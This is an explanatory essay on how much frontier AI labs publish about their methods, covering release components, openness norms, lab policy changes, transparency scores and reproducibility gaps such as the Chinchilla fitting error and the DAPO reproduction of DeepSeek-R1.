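# Open publication of frontier AI research and whether one lab's policy changes the pace of research

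## What does an AI lab share when it publishes, and what do researchers expect?

Open publication in artificial intelligence (AI) means making public the methods, code, data and trained models behind a research result. Universities and large technology companies both did this for most of the 2010s. Frontier labs, the organisations that train models at or near the highest current capability, now keep many of their methods private.

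The effect of this change on the pace of research is unclear. If several labs are pursuing the same ideas, another lab may find a withheld method within months, and publishing it would have advanced the field by only those months. If the method is hard to find, or consists of many small details that outsiders cannot guess, the delay could be much longer. The effect also depends a good deal on which parts of its work the lab withholds, since it can release them separately.

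### The pieces of a release

Suppose a lab has trained a language model, Larch, that matches the best existing models at half the training cost. The saving comes from a new way of selecting and ordering its training text.

The lab can share as little as the result and a few test scores. Competitors then know that the saving is possible, which helps their research directors decide where to spend money, but they have no description to work from.

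The lab can also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outsiders send text to Larch over the internet and receive its replies. They can measure the model's strengths and weaknesses on terms the lab sets, but they cannot examine or change its internals. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, which draws on 42 interviews, describes these limits for OpenAI's model GPT-3 in 2021. Outside researchers could not alter the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), remove layers or inspect its internal activity. The organisers of BigScience, a project to build an open model of the same kind, complained that they also lacked the training data and the checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training).

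In a paper, the lab would explain the idea behind Larch and report the experiments that support it. Frontier labs often write a technical report instead, which is the lab's own account of a model. It usually isn't peer reviewed, and the lab chooses how much of the method to include. A competent group can sometimes rebuild a method from a good description alone. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) cites Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 papers by writing their algorithms from scratch and succeeded with 63.4% of them. Raff published that figure in 2019, before the very large training runs of recent years, and if a group's first attempt to reproduce Larch failed, a second would be expensive.

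Much of the difficulty comes from the hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose for a training run. They include the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights) and the batch size (how many examples each step uses). If the lab leaves them out of its paper, another group has to search for values that work, and every trial takes computing time.

Training code removes more of the guesswork, since it often contains details recorded nowhere else. A group with enough money could run it to train its own version of Larch. But the data matter more than usual for this model, because the lab's discovery concerns the choice of text. A team with the code but not the text would have to assemble its own collection, which might not produce the same results.

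The weights are the very long list of numbers that training produces. To release them, the lab uploads them with a file that defines the model's structure. Anyone who downloads both can run Larch on their own machines, adapt it to new tasks and study its internals, without paying for the training. A model that anyone can download in this way is called open-weight, whether or not the lab also discloses its data and training method. A competitor could not readily work out from the weights alone how the lab had chosen the training text.

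Companies often call such models "open source", a term from ordinary software. In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) object that code and weights without documentation and training data do not give users the freedoms the term implies, such as the freedom to study and modify the system. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition for software, issued one for AI in October 2024 that requires code, weights and information about the training data. Critics wanted it to require the data itself.

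These distinctions matter for the pace of research because different groups lack different things. A rival frontier lab already has computers and a strong model of its own, so it would probably gain more from the selection method than from a copy of Larch. A university group would probably gain more from the weights, because it can do little with a method it cannot afford to use. Shevlane cites an estimate of about $5 million for the computing power behind GPT-3, and observes that an academic group would struggle to justify spending that much on a single paper.

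### Conferences, preprints and shared code

Machine-learning researchers have come to expect nearly all of these things from one another, and the way they publish reflects this. They publish mainly through annual conferences. Authors send papers of about eight pages to one of the large general conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) or to a more specialised one, reviewers judge their scientific merit, and the conference puts the accepted papers on its website. Many authors also post the paper on the free site arXiv as a preprint, a version that readers can see before peer review is complete, and the conferences generally tolerate this.

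Once a paper is out, its ideas belong to the literature, as Shevlane puts it. Anyone may use them, and the authors can demand only a citation. Company labs do sometimes apply for patents, but the practice is not widespread.

A typical project changes one thing about a familiar model and compares the result with similar models on standard tests, called benchmarks. That comparison is far easier when earlier authors have shared their materials. Authors therefore link to their code on GitHub, reviewers favor papers that do, and NeurIPS asks for the code behind a paper's experiments. When training is too expensive for others to repeat, colleagues expect the model's weights too. Some authors have always shared less. Researchers at Google and Facebook, for example, have published results from in-house datasets that the companies did not share.

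The classic statement of the principle behind open publication comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton, who described four norms of science in 1942. One norm held that findings belong to the scientific community. A discoverer earns recognition for a finding but no right to control its use, and secrecy breaks the norm. The idea is still current in AI research. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) quotes a May 2024 post in which Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued that research counts as science only if it is correct and reproducible, which requires a sufficiently detailed publication that the community can read.

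Researchers had to push for free access to papers. On 8 October 2001, forty members of the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned in a public letter, which Michael Jordan of Berkeley circulated. Universities paid $1,050 a year for unrestricted access to the journal, and individuals paid $120. The letter, *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* (Jordan, 2001), argued that authors received none of this money and should at least expect the widest possible distribution, which the internet now made easy. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who later became famous for their work on neural networks.

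They supported the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which Leslie Pack Kaelbling of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had founded in the spring of 2000, Gavaghan reported at the time in *The future's bright, the future's online*. Readers could download its articles for free, and authors kept the copyright. In 2007 the journal started a series for conference proceedings, which now publishes ICML's papers.

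The older journal's executive editor, Holte (2001), rejected the charge five days later in *Machine Learning journal*, replying that everyone could already access its articles electronically and that a new copyright agreement let authors give copies to students and colleagues. The dispute was about price and copyright. Both sides assumed that researchers would publish their results, and the letter contained no demand for code, data or trained models.

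### Why companies agreed to publish

In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, Albergotti (2024) reports that large technology firms recruited academics over the preceding decade by offering higher pay and promising that they could keep publishing. The promise mattered because a researcher who spent five years on secret work would have little to show the next employer. Shevlane points out that employers judge AI researchers by their papers, that advertisements for research posts ask for first-author publications at named conferences, and that some company labs consider publications when deciding on promotions.

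Companies then shared their research results with everyone else. Albergotti's example is Google's paper *Attention Is All You Need*, which described the transformer, the design OpenAI used for its GPT models.

What the companies got in return is less clear, and Shevlane says he has no strong answer. He suggests that labs that published brought prestige, that companies liked having experts available for product work, that some of the models were useful in products, and that some executives simply wanted AI to advance. He also suggests that companies may have been waiting for AI to become commercially valuable, and would become less academic when it did. Albergotti's reporting fits that last suggestion, since he found that leading firms began asking staff for secrecy after the release of ChatGPT.

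Apple is the best-known case of a company that changed its policy to suit researchers. To protect future products, it had forbidden its AI staff to publish, while Google and Facebook allowed theirs to. Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Bloomberg that Apple was "off the scale in terms of secrecy", a remark repeated by Cult of Mac. LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, told Business Insider that the policy could hinder Apple's hiring (*Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research*).

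In October 2016 Apple recruited Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, to direct its AI research. Early that December he showed a slide at the NeurIPS conference in Barcelona with the words "Can we publish? Yes. Do we engage with academia? Yes.", according to domain-b's *Apple to start publishing its AI research* (2016). He said the aim was to attract and keep talent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016). By the end of the month, Fortune (2016) had reported on the company's first AI paper. The press coverage contains no hiring figures, so the episode is stronger evidence of what Apple's managers believed about secrecy and recruitment than of how much the ban on publishing had hurt hiring.

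### Eleven years of conference papers

How far researchers live up to their own norms is something that Coakley and colleagues set out to count. Their study, which appeared in June 2026, covers 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, processed the text of each one. For the 52,328 papers that reported experiments, it recorded whether the text included each of seven things:

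- a link to code
- an openly available dataset
- the division of the data into portions for training and testing
- pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm in semi-formal language
- the hardware
- the software, with version numbers
- the set-up of the experiment

The team refined its questions on 400 papers that people had already labelled, then labelled a random 160 itself as a check. On code and datasets, the model's answers matched the human ones more than 90% of the time.

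| Share of papers reporting experiments | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to code | 13% | 69% |
| Open dataset | 68% | 91% |
| Both code and open dataset | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |
| All seven items | 0.1% | 1.7% |

Sharing code became customary much later than making papers free. In 2014, thirteen years after the resignations at *Machine Learning*, roughly one paper in eight linked to code.

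A link also doesn't guarantee usable code. The model did not check that links worked or that the code behind them was complete. In a 2016 study, Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting tried the code from 601 computer-science papers and could run only 48.3% of it. Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. That estimate is less certain than the counts because it relies on an earlier replication study of 22 papers, in which six of the seven with both code and data were reproducible, compared with five of the fifteen with data alone.

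Growth in the share of papers with code has slowed at two of the five conferences. At ICLR the share rose by about five percentage points a year up to 2021 and was flat from 2022 to 2024. At ICML the yearly gain fell from 5.7 points to 1.4 after 2022, though that is based on only two years of data. At the other three conferences the share was still rising by between four and five points a year. Papers that use open data but come without code account for much of the remaining gap, and made up 27% of the total in 2024. Another 9% used closed datasets, some of which will stay closed for privacy reasons.

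Formal rules seem to have contributed little to the improvement. Four of the conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, and ICLR added an optional statement. Coakley and colleagues compared the trends before and after these changes for each of the seven items at each conference, and found that improvement sped up in 15 of 35 cases, which is no better than chance.

From 2018 onwards, papers with at least one industry author documented their work more fully than academic papers on most of the measures, reversing the earlier pattern. Over the whole period, though, the difference could be due to chance. The industry share of papers has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now submit mainly work that resembles academic research, and may have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products. Such a survey does not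 cover methods that labs never submit, so conference papers can become more open while labs stop publishing their most valuable results.

Houssard asked whether academics in AI have adopted industry's habits. He drew about 9,250 papers from Papers with Code, an index that links preprints to their code. Academic teams had written about 80% of them, company teams 5% and mixed teams the rest. Academic teams had formally published 23.2% of their papers, mixed teams 14.3% and company teams 4.7%. The academic figure looks low for a field that relies so heavily on conferences, so the matching of records probably missed many papers, and the differences between the groups are more informative than the percentages themselves. Projects with company authors put more effort into the code, with fuller documentation and more contributors, and covered a narrower range of topics.

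On this evidence, purely academic teams still follow academic norms. Mixed teams of academic and company researchers had topics and publication habits closer to those of the companies, and their work drew the most attention, in citations and on GitHub. Houssard concludes that if academic and industrial norms are converging at all, they are converging through these collaborations, and largely toward the companies' norms.

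## How much do the leading labs publish now?

Conference papers can't show what a frontier lab has withheld, so the labs' own statements are a better guide. OpenAI's are the easiest to follow because the company has described its approach to publishing several times since 2015. Its commitments have shrunk over that time.

### OpenAI's changing promises

When OpenAI announced its founding as a non-profit on 11 December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). It linked this openness to not needing to make money.

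In a mission statement from when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI promised not to keep information private for private benefit, but expected to eventually create formal processes for keeping some things private. Its 2018 Charter went a little further, predicting that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", although the company was then publishing most of its AI research. The passage, which did not mention competitors, also said that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

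OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a transformer trained on public and licensed data to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's replies. The report gives few other details of how OpenAI built the model. The company left out the model's size, the hardware, the computing power, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

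The report does discuss one technical achievement at some length. A training run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive for engineers to repeat with different settings until they find good ones. OpenAI therefore developed infrastructure and optimization methods that behave predictably as models grow, and used small models to forecast how the large one would turn out. It forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, with the formula

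L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the computing power used in training, L is the loss, and c is the part of the loss that more computing power would never remove. OpenAI estimated a, b and c from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the resulting curve predicted the final loss accurately.

A rival could not do much with this. Earlier papers had already used formulas of the same form, as OpenAI acknowledged. OpenAI did not describe the valuable part, the optimization methods that made small models a reliable guide to large ones. It also left out the values of a, b and c, and its graph shows computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so nobody can read the actual amount from it. Competitors did learn that such forecasts were possible across a ten-thousandfold range, which would be useful to a lab deciding whether to pay for a very large run.

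OpenAI said at the time that it planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so widely and that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise" given how powerful it would become, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

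None of the five principles in OpenAI's most recent statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), includes a commitment to publish research. Altman promises to be open about changes to the principles, and describes the company's early nervousness about releasing the weights of its model GPT-2 as misplaced. OpenAI still had its 2018 Charter on its website in June 2026, and it has at least partly done what it foresaw there for safety research. It runs a blog for alignment work, introduced in *Hello World*, where researchers post notes and early ideas that they would not otherwise have published.

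### Google's delays and refusals

Google had more to lose from openness than OpenAI, which had built ChatGPT on the transformer, an architecture Google researchers had published. Early in 2023, Google told its researchers that they could publish AI papers only after the company had had time to use the findings in its products. The Washington Post reported the change, citing people familiar with the meeting where it was announced. Google had published several hundred AI studies since 2019, according to Fox Business. By February 2024, some leading firms had told employees to stop publishing altogether, according to Albergotti's article for Semafor.

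In April 2025, seven current and former researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, told the Financial Times that the lab had made its review process for papers tougher. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report. According to the report, DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made Google's Gemini models look worse than their rivals. One current researcher said they could not imagine the lab publishing the transformer paper today.

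The embargo may well matter less than the internal review. It delays other labs by six months at most, and by less if they find the method themselves in the meantime, while a paper that fails the review may never appear. The size of the effect is unknown because the researchers' accounts don't include how many papers were delayed or rejected. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) recalls DeepMind's response that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research elsewhere. Her article, from August 2026, gives no sign that the lab has since relaxed the rules.

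Nolan also reports that the policy may have made it harder for DeepMind to hire and keep researchers. DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. The figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information. Its founder, Tom Hurd, notes that the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules. Worry about hiring and keeping researchers also led Apple to change its policy in 2016. But the five current and former employees who spoke to Nolan about the recent departures blamed better offers from rivals, valuable stock at companies about to go public, poor morale and frustration with Google's place in the race. Freedom to publish is also unlikely to have been the reason that 14% of those who left in the past year went to OpenAI.

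By 2024, smaller companies were also limiting what they published. *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) reported that the software company ServiceNow was less likely to publish on technologies it was building into products, and that when it did, it replaced its proprietary datasets with public ones. Richard Socher, who runs the AI assistant company You.com, thought startups should write papers only once they were profitable. Cohere, a Toronto lab that sells language models, published a good deal through its research arm but withheld proprietary training data and some performance improvements.

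Sara Hooker, who then led that research arm, argued that the new secrecy was already slowing the field. As evidence, she cited the gap between proprietary and open models, which was wider for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, than for language models. Labs were still publishing freely when the field started to develop language models, but companies had begun to share less by the time multimodal models appeared. The comparison gives her argument some support, but secrecy may explain only part of the gap, because multimodal models were also newer in 2024 and open developers had had less time to catch up.

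### Open weights without a method

Unlike OpenAI and Google, Meta let anyone download the weights of its flagship Llama models, and for several years it was the best-known American company to do so. But as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out, Meta published no technical report when it released Llama 4 in 2025. Other groups had the model, but no full account from Meta of how it was trained.

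Meta has since moved toward closed flagship models, with Muse Spark succeeding Llama 4 in April 2026. It still released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August, the Hindustan Times reported.

Chinese labs have disclosed more about their methods. DeepSeek (2024) described its model's architecture in detail in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and disclosed that training used 14.8 trillion tokens of text and 2.788 million hours of processor time. It released the model's weights but not the training text. Moonshot AI has also released the weights of its model Kimi K3, according to Grasso (2026) in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche*.

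DeepSeek's report is probably more useful to a rival frontier lab than the weights of Llama 4, because the report describes design choices that the lab can test in its next training run.

Few developers release everything behind their models. Cohere's research arm came close in February 2024, when it released Aya, a model that works in 101 languages, along with its datasets so that others could recreate the model. In a recent assessment of thirteen companies, only IBM described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it.

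### Scoring the companies

That assessment is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities first compiled in 2023. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) used public information to score ten companies on 100 questions, such as whether a company discloses the size of its model, with one point for each disclosure. The average score was 37, and the highest was only a little over 50, according to The Atlantic's *We Don’t Actually Know If AI Is Taking Over Everything* (2023).

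The average rose to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that it had fallen to 40.69 a year later, which would put it almost back at its starting level.

Part of that fall comes from changes in the Index itself. The team rewrote the questions for 2025, so the two averages come from different tests. It also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, and all four finished in the bottom half. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 points each, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 45.5.

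Participation may also matter, because a company that prepares its own report can supply information that outsiders would struggle to find. The researchers contacted 23 companies, but only seven prepared their own reports. The researchers wrote six more themselves.

Some of the decline is nonetheless real. Meta fell from 60 points to 31, and the French lab Mistral from 55 to 18. Harder questions alone would lower every company's score without reversing the ranking. Among the six companies that the team has scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, OpenAI fell from second to fifth, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose from fifth to first. Stanford HAI also cites Meta's missing report on Llama 4 and Google's documents for Gemini 2.5, which came so late that British lawmakers questioned whether Google was keeping its public commitments.

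The total score is a rough guide to what rival researchers can learn, because the Index covers much besides methods. A company can gain points by disclosing its energy use, the wages of the people who label its data, or the effects of its products on society, all of which would help a competitor little. The training data and the amount of computing power are more relevant here, and they are two of the four subjects on which the researchers found the whole industry opaque.

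The Index's mixture of subjects also helps to explain why it rates DeepSeek as opaque even though DeepSeek's technical reports are detailed. On average, developers that release weights score higher than those that don't, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for much of the difference. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, three of the most influential open-weight developers, all scored poorly. IBM scored 95 points, the highest in the Index's history, but it doesn't train frontier models, so its openness is of limited help to anyone trying to learn how the strongest models work.

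### Counting startup papers

Loisel, Sandoval-Lentisco and Ioannidis counted publications from 317 private AI companies that had been worth at least $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. Their July 2026 preprint, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, covers journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints on which someone from the company was in a leading author position. Xu (许, 2026) reports in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* that the search found 2,077 publications, 1,389 of them peer-reviewed.

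More than half of the companies, 166 of the 317, had led none of these. In 2025 the whole group led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide, about one in a thousand, according to the Korean newspaper Herald Business. A few companies produced most of the influential work. OpenAI received 39.4% of the citations, and Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company, received 26.6%. Even at OpenAI, which employs about 4,500 people, only eight researchers had written five or more of the qualifying papers. A company's value had almost no correlation with the number of papers it led (0.017, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

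John Ioannidis, who studies research methods at Stanford, came to the subject from medicine. He was an early critic of Theranos, a blood-testing company that raised money for technology it had never described in a peer-reviewed paper and that turned out to be a fraud. His main concern is whether anyone can verify what AI companies claim. The study is less informative about how quickly rivals learn from one another.

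The sample contains only private startups, so it excludes Google and Meta. Many of the companies in it build products with other people's models, and a company with no new method has nothing to withhold. The study also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their work. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, told Xu that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the work and build on it.

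The citation figures also reflect past publication. Citations take years to accumulate, so OpenAI's large share is probably due in large part to papers from its more open period. A company that published its methods in 2018 and has kept its later ones secret would still count as one that publishes.

The study fits a plausible account of companies' incentives. A drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from it, because a patent stops others from selling the drug. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, told Xu that AI companies usually gain little from disclosing a technical advance. Google held patents on parts of the transformer, but nobody paid it to use the design, according to Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta. Chinese startups in the sample published more consistently than American ones, Grasso reports, so the incentives evidently don't lead every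 company to the same policy.

### Proofs from an unreleased model

Counting papers has become even harder since AI models began to produce them. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs of n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, a problem the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The company found the disproof while testing a model it had not yet released.

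Ten more results followed that summer. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that each one solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem in those fields. An internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, found the solutions, and people then used the same model to write them up, according to OpenAI's announcement as quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI also released versions of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

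OpenAI said that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in computing, at its prices for an existing model. Its wording suggests that this was the total, although Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, took it as the cost of each problem. He also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how often the model succeeds.

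OpenAI made a far larger release on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by a still unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of them included Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported. In September, OpenAI had used the same model's work to make a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Leading mathematicians were publicly disagreeing about that claim by the end of October, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek news site Enikos.

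Mathematicians can check the proofs in these manuscripts line by line and build on the correct ones without knowing anything about the model. OpenAI says its result from May has already led to further research by others.

AI researchers get much less from a proof. They learn that a model can do this kind of mathematics, which may encourage them to attempt something similar, but they don't learn what data, training method or computing power went into the model. Other labs, including Anthropic and Google, have begun to report mathematical advances by their models in the same way. Anthropic's came from an unreleased research version of its model Claude, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). A lab could therefore publish hundreds of papers in a year, and do well in a count like the one by Loisel and his colleagues, without disclosing any new method for building AI.

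## What do published papers leave out?

A paper about a new way of building AI models rarely contains everything another group would need to reproduce the result. A lab may leave something out to protect its lead. Its researchers may also run out of room, or never think to write down a habit that everyone on the team shares. A lab that adopted a more open publication policy could quickly publish what it had withheld on purpose, but would still leave out much of what its researchers had never written down.

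### The usual gaps

Frontier labs tend to be vaguest about training data, and even DeepSeek's detailed report on V3 did not come with the training text. Another group would want to know the text's sources and its mixture, meaning the shares that come from web pages, books, computer code and so on. The mixture affects what a model is good at. Without knowing it, a group can compare possible mixtures only by training a model on each one, and small models are an imperfect guide to large ones.

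Labs also filter what they collect, removing duplicates, advertising and badly written pages. Two groups could start with the same copy of the web and end up with very different collections because they used different filters. A paper on the imaginary model Larch that listed every source but not the filter would omit much of the discovery.

Hyperparameters left out of papers matter more as models grow. An academic team with a small model can try twenty learning rates, but a frontier lab can't do that with its largest model, so a rival's published settings would be more useful to the lab.

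Training infrastructure is the hardware and software that let thousands of processors train one model. The software has to divide the model among the processors, move data between them quickly and recover when one of them fails. A group without this infrastructure might understand a method perfectly and still have a training run that is slow or keeps crashing.

Papers often omit even basic facts about the computing they used. To prepare a test based on 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (*RECLAIM*, 2026) had to estimate how much processor time one central experiment from each paper would take. They could take the figure directly from only 20 of the papers.

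Papers also mostly describe the design that worked. The researchers may have tried a dozen others first, and readers who don't know which ones failed will try some of them again. Reports of failed experiments are probably most valuable to outsiders when an idea works in small models but not in large ones, because otherwise only a group that can pay for a large run would find out.

The last common gap is newer and concerns how labs teach models to reason. They set the models problems and reward correct answers, a form of reinforcement learning. The recipe includes the problems, the rule for scoring answers, the formula for updating the model, and small adjustments that keep the training from going wrong. A lab can publish the formula without the adjustments, and other groups may not realise anything is missing until their own training stalls.

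### Gaps that nobody intended

Unintended gaps are harder to spot than deliberate ones, because the authors may not know about them. People who do skilled work know many things they have never put into words, which philosophers call tacit knowledge. An experienced engineer may glance at a graph of a model's loss and see that the learning rate is too high, but be unable to write down a rule for it. Authors also leave out things they could easily have written down, because conference papers are short.

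*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes Edward Raff's attempt to reproduce 255 papers dated from 1984 to 2017, each of which proposed at least one new algorithm. The study is useful here because most of the papers came out before frontier labs became secretive. Raff avoided looking at the authors' code, and generally counted a paper as reproduced if his own version confirmed at least three quarters of its claims.

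He failed to reproduce 93 of the papers but rarely suspected that their results were false. He hadn't recorded why each attempt failed, but he remembered four common reasons: ambiguous notation, missing steps, equations whose derivatives the authors had not worked out, and missing hyperparameters or other details that looked minor but made a large difference. Papers that gave their hyperparameters were significantly easier to reproduce.

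Raff also sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. He received replies about 26 and went on to reproduce 22 of those. Of the 24 papers for which he received no reply, he reproduced one. Many of the researchers who replied presumably knew something that their papers left out and were happy to share it. The difference may exaggerate how much their answers helped, though, because Raff suggests that getting a reply may have made him try harder. Researchers who answer questions may also write clearer papers.

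Papers seem to leave out details partly for lack of space. The papers that Raff had to read six or more times before he could implement them were, on average, about three to six pages shorter than the easier ones. But papers with an appendix, which gives more room for detail, were no easier to reproduce.

Raff's results are less encouraging for anyone hoping to reproduce a frontier model. He had access to a computing cluster, a large group of connected machines, but never managed to reproduce a paper that needed one. He suspected that such papers left out details of how the machines were organised, or that the software for spreading machine-learning work across a cluster was still immature. He was also only one person, choosing papers that interested him, and he could consult lecture notes on some of the better-known algorithms. The success rate for frontier work is therefore probably far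 lower than his rate of nearly two thirds. Even so, more than a third of his attempts failed, although few of the authors are likely to have been hiding anything.

### An error in the Chinchilla paper

Missing information can also hide a mistake. In 2022 DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann published an influential paper on how to divide a fixed amount of computation between making a model larger and training it on more text. To find the best balance, they trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another name for weights). They then used the results to train a model called Chinchilla.

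The team analysed the results in three ways. In the third, it fitted a formula to the final loss of each model:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set became. The two fractions are the added loss from having too small a model and from having too little text. A larger α or β makes the corresponding fraction shrink faster as N or D grows.

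Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat this analysis in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the results of the individual training runs, so they reconstructed them from a chart in which each dot represented one model. They extracted each dot's exact position from the file to get the model's size and the computing power used to train it, and matched the dot's colour to the chart's colour scale to get the loss. They recovered 245 data points and set aside five of them as outliers.

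DeepMind's formula fitted the remaining 240 badly for two reasons. First, the paper rounded β to 0.28, while a comment in the source file behind the published version gave it as 0.2849. The rounding makes the last fraction in the formula about 13% too large for a training set of 100 billion tokens. Second, DeepMind's software for finding the best values averaged the errors over the data points when it should have added them up, so the search stopped too early. The original authors confirmed this.

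The slip changed the advice a reader would take from the formula. If a lab's computing budget C grows, the best model size grows in proportion to Cᵃ, where a = β/(α + β). If a is 0.5, the lab should increase the model and the text at the same rate. DeepMind's third analysis gave 0.454, which favours increasing the text faster, while Besiroglu and colleagues got 0.513. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter, and the corrected one about 20.

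DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 training tokens per parameter, and two of the paper's three analyses pointed to roughly that ratio, so a careful reader could have ignored the third. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed the paper's main advice. The error most likely misled people who used the published numbers directly, for example in theoretical work on why larger models perform better.

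The range DeepMind reported for *a*, 0.454 to 0.455, was a clue that something was wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would have required about 600,000 training runs. The Chinchilla paper did not include a table of the individual results, which would have let any reader repeat the fit and find the problem. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on formulas of this type, found that authors often failed to report details that others would need to reproduce their conclusions.

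### The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and a report on its training. The report disclosed much more than OpenAI had about its reasoning model, o1. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce R1's results from the public description. The team came from Tsinghua University, the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

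They started with Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. DeepSeek had applied its own reinforcement learning to the same model, so the two groups' scores are comparable. DeepSeek's version scored 47% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students.

The basic algorithm, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), was already public. In the team's version, the model writes 16 answers to each mathematics problem. A program compares each one with the known solution and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each answer is than the rest of its group:

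advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these advantages. To keep training stable, the algorithm also limits how far each token's probability can move in one round, usually to 20% above or below its previous value.

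A plain implementation scored 30%, 17 points below DeepSeek's score. The team looked for the causes and fixed them one at a time.

| Version | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | |
| Ignore answers that were cut off | 36% | 6 |
| Let probabilities rise further | 38% | 2 |
| Penalise long answers gradually | 41% | 3 |
| Count every token equally | 42% | 1 |
| Skip problems with nothing to teach | 50% | 8 |
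| DeepSeek's version | 47% | |

The first fix changed how the program handled answers that were too long. By default, it cut off any answer that passed the length limit and penalised it, even if the reasoning up to that point was sound. The team made the algorithm ignore these answers, and later added a penalty that increases gradually with length. An answer of up to 16,384 tokens gets no penalty, one of 18,432 loses half a point, and one that reaches the limit of 20,480 loses a full point.

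The 20% limit on changes in probability caused a different problem. A token with a probability of 1% could rise only to 1.2% in one round, while a token at 90% could rise almost to certainty. The model therefore increasingly favored tokens that were already likely, and its answers to some problems became nearly identical, so it stopped finding new approaches. Raising the upper limit to 28% without changing the lower one kept the answers more varied.

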